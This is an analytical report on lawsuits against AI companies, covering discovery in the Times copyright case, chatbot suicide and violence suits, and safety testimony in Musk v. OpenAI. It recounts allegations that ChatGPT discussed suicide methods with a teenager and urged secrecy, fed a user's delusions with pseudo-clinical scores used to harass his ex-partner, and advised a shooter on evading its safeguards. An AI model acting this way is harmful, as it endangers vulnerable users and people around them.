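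Wang had by then ordered OpenAI to produce those 78 million conversations and a further 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the 88 million predate the filter OpenAI built to block regurgitation, so they may show what the model did without it. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the larger set had been available on one of the inspection machines since April 2025, although OpenAI had spent months opposing its release.

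On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked Wang for sanctions that would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, including for the 0.00012 percent figure, while letting the publishers use them as examples of how ChatGPT works. They also asked the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT regurgitated their work on a substantial scale. OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Neither judge appears to have ruled on the motion.

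OpenAI's statements may have been narrower than the publishers suggest. It told the court that it couldn't search "all its outputs", and searching 88 million conversations already in a convenient format is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. The older sets also contain no conversations in which ChatGPT consulted the web, so they couldn't have replaced the new sample. But it is hard to see why OpenAI would tell a judge how difficult it would be to de-identify 20 million conversations without mentioning that it had already de-identified 78 million. Monaco may not have had the earlier project in mind, though the publishers say he had worked on part of it.

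Minnesota's lawyers had a similar experience with Philip Morris, which denied having indexes but turned out to have databases. In both cases, the judge couldn't tell from the company's description what its systems could do, and the plaintiffs found out by repeatedly questioning its representatives. This is expensive, and the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

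## Chatbot injury suits: conversations, warnings and internal flags

The Times needed two years to get ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI. A family suing over a death often has the conversations when it first calls a lawyer, because the person who died left a phone that was still logged in. Suits over deaths and injuries therefore tend to begin with good evidence of what a chatbot wrote to one person but very little of what the company knew.

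### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her lawyers described it as the country's first wrongful death suit of this kind against an AI company.

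Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. It didn't invoke Section 230. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, because the company hadn't explained why words a language model strings together should count as speech. She also accepted that the app was a product. Garcia could therefore sue over its design, including its weak age checks, but not over ideas the characters expressed. The company could raise the First Amendment again later.

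Discovery might have shown whether anyone at Character Technologies had tested how its characters responded to suicidal teenagers. In January 2026, ten months before the trial was due, Garcia and several other families settled with the company and Google. The parties didn't disclose the terms, and the companies' internal records remain largely unpublished. Character Technologies had by then stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

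### Where the Raines' claims came from

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed two months later, contains a lot of detail about OpenAI, nearly all of it from sources other than the company's files.

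The conversations came from Adam's own account. He started using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024, and within a few months was writing to it about his anxiety and then about suicide. When he said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". The lawyers allege that it also discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They count a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 and more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI objects to how the lawyers selected the quotations but hasn't called them fake.

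The claims about OpenAI's rules came from documents the company had published. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. ChatGPT had previously refused to discuss self-harm, according to the lawyers, but in the Model Spec OpenAI told it to give people space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from the list of "disallowed content" and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

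Anyone can check these claims against the originals. The lawyers' summary leaves out that the 2024 text also told the model to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources. OpenAI revises the Model Spec and trains its models separately, so the date of a revision doesn't show when, or whether, ChatGPT began to behave differently.

The lawyers also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing and overruled people who wanted to delay the launch. Much of this was public a year before the suit. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressure to finish the tests in about a week, and that the company had planned its launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful. When Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team there, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken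 a backseat to shiny products".

The Post's report was mainly about tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A company could rush those tests and still carefully examine how its model talks to a distressed teenager, or do the reverse. Only internal records could show what OpenAI did about the danger the Raines are suing over. The lawyers evidently didn't have those records, because they sued ten unidentified employees who had allegedly bypassed the testing rules and promised to add the names once they learned them. The launch emails would have given them at least some of the names.

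In their original complaint, the Raines claimed that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. That count may not come from OpenAI's internal records, because OpenAI lets outside developers run text through its moderation tool, and anyone with Adam's messages could have produced a similar count. A count made that way would show that OpenAI had software able to recognize the danger, but not that anyone saw an alert while Adam was alive. His parents argue that OpenAI could have acted on such signals, since it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

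### OpenAI's defense and the memorial records

OpenAI responded in November 2025, denying that it caused Adam's death. It told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users from bypassing safeguards. That last argument is weak as a matter of safety, because a company with many teenage users should expect some of them to ignore the rules, as Judge Biedscheid concluded about Meta's chatbots. Adam's history is a much more serious issue, since the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death.

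Both sides' numbers could be right. If OpenAI's count is close to 100 and each referral answered a different flagged message, about seven in ten of the 377 flagged messages got no referral. A jury would also want to know what the other replies said and whether referrals became rarer over time.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the quoted chats "require more context" and that it had filed the transcripts under seal. The Raines chose to keep only part of them sealed. A company that accuses its opponents of quoting selectively would normally want the public to read the rest. OpenAI said it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it made public. That is a fair reason, but the family's privacy was most at stake, and the family preferred more disclosure.

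OpenAI could also use discovery against the Raines. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had asked them for documents about Adam's memorial services, including photographs, videos, eulogies and attendance lists. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. It had a plausible purpose, since the people who attended knew Adam and might testify about his state of mind. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of his friends, teachers and doctors in an ordinary written question. There seems to be no public ruling on the request. In December OpenAI promised to seek only information "relevant to the case", which excludes very little, since even a eulogy is arguably relevant. A judge would do better to ask whether the request is proportional. Other bereaved parents have probably read about it, and some have probably decided not to sue as a result.

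### The California proceeding

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve suits against OpenAI into a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). The plaintiffs in seven of the suits had petitioned for this, predicting that discovery would involve terabytes of data, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The Raines had sued months before most of the others, so they had the most to lose from waiting. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. In the meantime, the lawyers still had to negotiate over incomplete answers to discovery requests, but neither side could ask a judge to compel an answer.

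By late July the proceeding had grown to about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits and expected them to join the proceeding. One is over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and the other two are by people who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

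As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have set a trial date, and no internal records of GPT-4o's testing seem to have become public through the lawsuit. More than a year after the Raines sued, the public knows little more about those tests than newspapers reported in 2024.

Some documents may come out first in federal court. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, reasoning that the state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Like Meta, OpenAI may have to persuade more than one judge to keep the same records secret.

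### A flag that reached the victim by email

A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe had no chat logs. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April, alleges that after months of heavy GPT-4o use, her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a professional, he answered that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". ChatGPT also produced dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent, and he used the reports to harass her.

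Doe alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. The next day an employee reviewed the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", decided the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. No court has ruled on whether Doe's allegations about OpenAI's conduct are true.

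Her lawyers write that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed the classifier, the program that assigned the flag. Discovery hadn't started. According to a footnote, Doe relied on reports and messages the man had sent her and on his emails with OpenAI, which he had copied to her. The lawsuit made a private email public, and other plaintiffs now know what to ask for by name, an advantage that Minnesota's lawyers had to fight for in the tobacco case.

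The flag's existence doesn't support the lawyers' inference that such content must be widespread on ChatGPT, because a company would also build a filter for a very rare danger if it were grave enough. OpenAI had already described automated monitors for requests about biological weapons, so only the name and perhaps the scope of this classifier were new.

The employee may have restored the account because they had to decide only whether the man was planning to make a weapon of mass destruction, concluded that he wasn't, and closed the case. If so, the classifier had flagged a dangerous user but misidentified the danger, and OpenAI had no good way to refer him to someone who handled stalking. Doe's lawyers could test this explanation by requesting the reviewer's notes and instructions, and records of how often reviewers reverse a deactivation. Those records would be useful to any company that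 has people check its automated flags.

Doe wants a court to order OpenAI to warn people whom its records identify as targets. California has imposed a similar duty on psychotherapists since 1976, when its Supreme Court held that they must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge whether a threat is serious, while OpenAI would have to make that judgment about strangers, including some who are writing fiction.

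### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to the lawsuits, the company had flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public (2026)). She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

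Ten days after the shooting, The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the first account in 2025, and that some had wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided against it. OpenAI said the account hadn't met its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. Here too, the public learned about an internal safety decision from a newspaper before anyone sued.

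There is a case for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users would go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would send the police to the homes of 9,990 people who were never going to hurt anyone. But the police may know things that OpenAI doesn't. Officers had already been to Van Rootselaar's home over mental health concerns, so a report that seemed inconclusive to OpenAI might have worried them a great deal. This supports a lower threshold, at least where the police can check a name against their records before visiting anyone.

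Seven suits were filed in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026 on behalf of people killed or injured in the shooting. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective product. British Columbia's government has also sued.

The flag makes these cases harder for OpenAI to defend. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It can't easily claim ignorance about a user whose account its staff discussed and banned. If courts accept that defense when the company hadn't flagged the user but reject it when it had, a company will be safer in court if it never looks for dangerous users. The tobacco companies responded to a similar incentive by closing a laboratory.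 Plaintiffs can reduce that incentive by suing over the product's design, since a claim that ChatGPT shouldn't help anyone plan violence doesn't depend on whether OpenAI was watching a particular user.

Since the shooting, OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The first promise is especially important because Van Rootselaar had a second account, and a ban offers little protection if the user can simply sign up again.

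British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who has also been investigating, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October 2026 the company asked a provincial court to review that order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). By then the plaintiffs in California had the chat logs and were arguing over whether the public could read them.

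### Why the judge opened the logs

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the logs sealed and ordered their release on December 8. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the history of public access to court records, and that Corley found it had not done so.

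OpenAI relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, the statute that protects email. It covers services that let people send and receive messages, and services that store or process data for the public. ChatGPT doesn't clearly belong to either group. An email provider carries messages between people, but someone typing to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own software, so the company is arguably a party to the conversation. ChatGPT does, however, store and process what people type. Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the statute applies to ChatGPT, not that it never protects chatbot conversations. A company that made the argument in more detail might therefore persuade another judge.

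OpenAI's other arguments for sealing relied on the interests of third parties, citing the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. But the police hadn't requested sealing, the province opposed it, and in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had come forward to claim a privacy interest. Corley also considered a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because so much had already appeared in the press. Mother Jones had published two articles that fall based on unnamed sources, one of which reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards. Leaks made it harder for OpenAI to keep the originals secret, as they had for the tobacco companies.

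At the plaintiffs' request, Corley kept one category of conversations closed to the public, those with practical guidance on weapons or explosives. She gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing these under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems is a central issue in the cases.

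Withholding the weapons material is sensible, since publishing it could help the next attacker. But it is also the part researchers would most need to read to learn how the safeguards failed. Corley could let a few experts see it under a protective order, but probably only for work on the lawsuits themselves, as in the Times case.

*Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs planned to file amended complaints quoting the conversations at length. The full logs will be more useful than those excerpts because they also include ChatGPT's good replies.

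### What one log can measure

Safety testers usually run short conversations with a model that has no history with the user. Adam Raine's log covers seven months. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. A researcher can use a log like his to measure how much they weaken. She could mark every message that shows distress, record whether ChatGPT refused, offered help or went along, and compare the results by month, conversation length and model version. If, for example, ChatGPT gave crisis resources after 60 percent of such messages in the first ten minutes of a session and 15 percent after two hours, developers would know to examine long sessions, though they would have to check other users' logs before calling it a general pattern. Van Rootselaar's logs could also show how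 soon she returned after the ban and whether ChatGPT responded differently on the second account.

One log can't show how often this happens, because lawyers look for the cases that ended worst. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. We can learn almost nothing from fifty lawsuits about how ChatGPT treats the rest of these users. A random sample of conversations, like the one in the Times case, would be far more informative.

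The suits also don't show whether ChatGPT raises the number of suicides. The petition for coordination cites 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of them would have written to it about how they felt. If ChatGPT talked 500 people out of suicide and contributed to the deaths of 500 others, the total wouldn't change, and only the families of those who died would have a reason to sue.

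Even in a single case, it is uncertain whether a chatbot's replies caused the harm. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Mathias Habib's father said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. This is evidence of what he and the chatbot discussed, but a philosophy student's log might look the same. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after OpenAI revised its Model Spec in February 2025. His lawyers say the revision caused the increase, but he may instead have been writing more because he was getting worse. A jury can still reasonably find that particular replies contributed to one death, much as it could if a person had written them.

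OpenAI can measure the effect on users in general better than any plaintiff can. Companies often release a change to a random portion of their users first. If OpenAI did this with a new way of responding to people in crisis, it could compare how often users with and without the change wrote about suicide over the following month. The plaintiffs should ask whether it has run such a comparison.

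## Musk v. OpenAI: safety decisions examined under oath

The ChatGPT injury suits have no trial date yet, but a jury in Oakland has already heard from former OpenAI employees and directors about the company's safety practices. They testified in the spring of 2026 in a suit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the trial produced evidence about OpenAI's safety practices but no findings on them.

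### The claim and the verdict

Musk helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed the charity's mission of benefiting humanity in order to enrich insiders. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted the court to change the company's structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and award damages. Altman testified that OpenAI could only have raised enough money by adding a for-profit arm.

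The trial took place before Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the federal social media cases. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors had two claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18 they took less than two hours to decide unanimously that the statute of limitations barred both. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021.

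The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. In July he won an order that could lead to a hearing for his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, though Swift and Wilts (2026) point out that the judge has been skeptical of those claims.

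The most important testimony about safety concerned events from 2022 to 2024. The jurors concluded that Musk already knew enough to sue by then, so they did not need to decide whether any of this testimony was true.

### A release that skipped the review

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. She testified that the company had shifted its attention from research to products and had dissolved her team in 2024. OpenAI also disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that OpenAI let team members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, so she left. The press had already covered the end of both teams in 2024.

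Campbell also testified about the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

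The New York Times had reported the release in India in June 2024, relying on Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee. Microsoft initially denied to the newspaper that the test had used GPT-4. Campbell's testimony therefore added little information, but it turned a former employee's newspaper account into sworn evidence that OpenAI's lawyers could challenge.

On cross-examination, the lawyers mostly challenged Campbell on other subjects. She agreed that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, which Microsoft supplied, but added that the mission didn't necessarily need it. She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That concession was an effective answer to Musk, who presented himself as the defender of AI safety, but it has no bearing on whether anyone reviewed GPT-4 before people in India used it.

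OpenAI also publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, which give some information about its current practice but don't show how often a release has skipped the Deployment Safety Board. A table listing every release with the date of the board's review and the date the first users got the model could show this. Musk's lawyers had little reason to present one, because a single striking lapse helped their argument that OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and a table might have shown that many other releases went through the review properly.

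### What the directors were told

Tasha McCauley was one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, and she resigned after he returned a few days later. In the parts of her recorded deposition that jurors watched, she described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behavior and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also testified that they increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the for-profit business, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

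Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) notes that such criticisms of Altman weren't new. Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired him, had said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's lawyers couldn't question McCauley in front of the jury because her testimony was recorded.

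OpenAI's main answer is a summary, published in March 2024, of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety. The two are hard to separate, since a board that can't rely on its chief executive's reports can't tell whether safety reviews are taking place. Jurors weighing McCauley's account would still have wanted to know what the investigators concluded. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the findings from the jury, arguing that they could unfairly sway or confuse jurors, according to PYMNTS.

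The jury heard weaker evidence for another accusation. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School testifying as an expert on nonprofits, about this. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This is a good point, because nobody can know a model is safe enough to skip the review until someone has reviewed it. But Schizer was assuming Molo's facts were true, so his answer isn't evidence that Altman did it. The Wall Street Journal had published a similar story in March 2025.

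Under questioning by a lawyer for Microsoft, Schizer acknowledged that he knew little about AI. The questioning moved from safety reviews to money, and the lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer said it could have had more money.

### Brockman's diary

Without the lawsuit, the public would almost certainly never have seen the diary that Brockman kept during OpenAI's early years. In an entry from November 2017, he wrote that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the nonprofit and then convert it to a company three months later. He also wondered what would get him to a billion dollars.

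The diary helped Musk get to trial. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers found that one interpretation of the circumstantial evidence, including the diary, supported his fraud claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI may face a day of reckoning in the tort lawsuit* (2026). She ruled only that a jury could believe Musk.

OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had taken the entries out of context. Brockman wrote them while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. Other exhibits give this reading some support. According to The Verge's running list of exhibits, Brockman and co-founder Ilya Sutskever were worried about how much control Musk would have. OpenAI argued throughout the trial that Musk had been happy with a for-profit company as long as he expected to run it.

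The diary is excellent evidence of what one founder thought about money and control in 2017, but much weaker evidence of how OpenAI later decided whether a model was safe to release. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer quoted by Axios, calls the diary "striking precisely because it is rare" and expects executives' chatbot conversations to become the usual equivalent within a decade. If he is right, future plaintiffs may get a running record of a safety manager's worries in the week before a launch.

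### What a rival will pay for

A competitor can afford litigation that would ruin most plaintiffs. Schizer alone charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified. Musk also had a reason to want the evidence made public, because anything that embarrassed OpenAI might help xAI, whereas a grieving family may reasonably prefer a private settlement.

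That motive isn't entirely reliable. Musk texted Brockman about a settlement two days before the trial began, according to AllMind's *Musk texted OpenAI's Brockman about settlement two days before trial began*. In the text, Musk appears to threaten the reputations of OpenAI's leaders, and OpenAI wanted to show it to the jury as proof that he was using the case to attack a competitor. If the two sides had settled that weekend, Campbell might never have testified.

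A rival who sues over safety also exposes his own company to scrutiny. Musk tried to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial and failed. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it created some risk and then agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. This is a fair point about Musk's motives, but the two companies' accusations of carelessness don't measure how safe either one is.

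The larger distortion comes from the legal claim, which concerns a broken charitable promise and so makes the founders' emails from 2015 highly relevant and the results of a model's safety tests only marginally so. The effect is even clearer in an antitrust suit that two of Musk's companies, X and xAI, filed in Texas in August 2025, alleging that Apple and OpenAI broke the law by building ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. During discovery, the companies asked for the files of Jan Leike, the former co-leader of the Superalignment team, who had probably written a good deal about OpenAI's safety problems. 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* reports that the court refused because Leike had nothing to do with the Apple deal.

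The plaintiffs also asked for all of Apple's documents about its rules for employees' use of chatbots. They argued that Apple had called ChatGPT the safest chatbot while restricting its own staff's use of it. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray ordered Apple to produce the rules but not the documents discussing them. He reasoned that Apple might have wanted safeguards for every AI product, or that ChatGPT might have been the safest available and still have needed some. His ruling was sensible for an antitrust case, but a safety researcher would have wanted the documents he excluded because they could have shown which explanation was right.

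### Messages set to disappear

The Texas case also shows how evidence can be deleted before anyone requests it. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying messages. Its main evidence was a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and that Musk later directed employees to XChat, his own company's equivalent. Musk set their messages to disappear within a week. The former officer said that executives' messages disappeared sooner when the information was more sensitive.

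By then xAI was already suing OpenAI in California, which should have triggered its duty to preserve relevant evidence. The former officer didn't recall anyone telling him to save anything. He had since gone to work for OpenAI, so he had a reason to help it, and he could describe only his four months at xAI. But he was testifying under oath about messages he had exchanged with Musk. Courts had also criticized Musk's side before, including one in the California case that wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of Musk's text messages.

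OpenAI had asked xAI to admit or deny that its executives used disappearing-message tools to discuss matters relevant to the suit. By OpenAI's account, xAI first objected that the question was irrelevant, then denied the claim because it wasn't aware of any such messages. That denial is very weak evidence that none were sent, since a company wouldn't find messages it had deleted. OpenAI wanted the judge to treat the claim as admitted, ban disappearing messages for business at the plaintiffs' companies, and appoint a neutral forensic expert to investigate.

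On May 13, Ray ordered the plaintiffs to finish producing XChat and text messages by June 3 and to search Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts. He didn't decide whether xAI had destroyed evidence, and there appears to be no public ruling on that question. On May 29, OpenAI said it had received ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages. X replied that Musk wasn't a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). In June the district judge, Mark Pittman, upheld the order on the emails, partly because xAI's finance chief had sent company updates to Musk's SpaceX address.

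A court order to produce messages can't recover deleted ones. Apple announced the ChatGPT deal on June 10, 2024, and Musk publicly threatened to sue over it around August 12, 2025. If xAI's leaders had their messages set to delete after one week and changed that only on the day he threatened to sue, messages from the first fourteen months would already have been gone. OpenAI argues that the duty to preserve messages began on the day of Apple's announcement, when Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. That seems a stretch, because threatening to ban devices doesn't amount to threatening a lawsuit.

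OpenAI now faces a similar accusation in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets. Apple told the court on August 31, 2026, that OpenAI was actively destroying evidence, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). OpenAI has called Apple's allegations in the case a "witch hunt".

In September, Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, settled its Texas claims against Apple on confidential terms but continued its case against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused to let OpenAI see the agreement.

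Disappearing messages would be especially damaging in a safety lawsuit, because people tend to express doubts more frankly in a chat than in a formal report. The Instagram employees who watched lawyers edit their slides in July 2023 left a record that a judge could order Meta to produce three years later. XChat's one-week setting would have deleted that record by the middle of July 2023.

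## The state suits against OpenAI and how an AI order could be written

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026, mainly over what it had told the public about ChatGPT's safety. Two also go well beyond child safety, asking judges to restrict how the company tests autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

### Safety claims as consumer deception

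Florida filed first, on June 1. No state had previously sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). The full text of the complaint's first paragraph is "Not so," with a footnote citing OpenAI's page on parental controls. The state's lawyers then quote the company's marketing, including a post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". They allege that ChatGPT has aided mass shooters, encouraged suicide and given users false information. They claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and plead the rest "upon information and belief".

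To prove deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest thing to prove in the families' suits. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

The theory's weakness is that "helps keep teens safe" is difficult to prove false, since a product can do that and still fail some users, as seat belts do. A specific promise is easier to check. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the later complaints cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. OpenAI's records would show whether it kept that pledge, but few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because of it. If courts treat such pledges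 as advertising, companies will probably make vaguer ones. Florida also uses OpenAI's warnings about human extinction as evidence that it knew ChatGPT was dangerous, which gives executives a reason to stop discussing the risks of AI in public.

A judge could remedy deception by ordering OpenAI to change its advertisements, without requiring any change to the model. That is probably one reason Florida brought ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance, some of which could support an order to change the product.

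### Eight more states, then Texas

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which contrasts the group with the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. On October 23 Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of the ten suits.

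Iowa asked to hire a private law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, on a contingent fee, which normally means a share of the money recovered. Steven Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, called this cost-effective and in the public interest. The arrangement lets a small office sue a very rich company, but a firm paid this way earns nothing extra for a well-written injunction.

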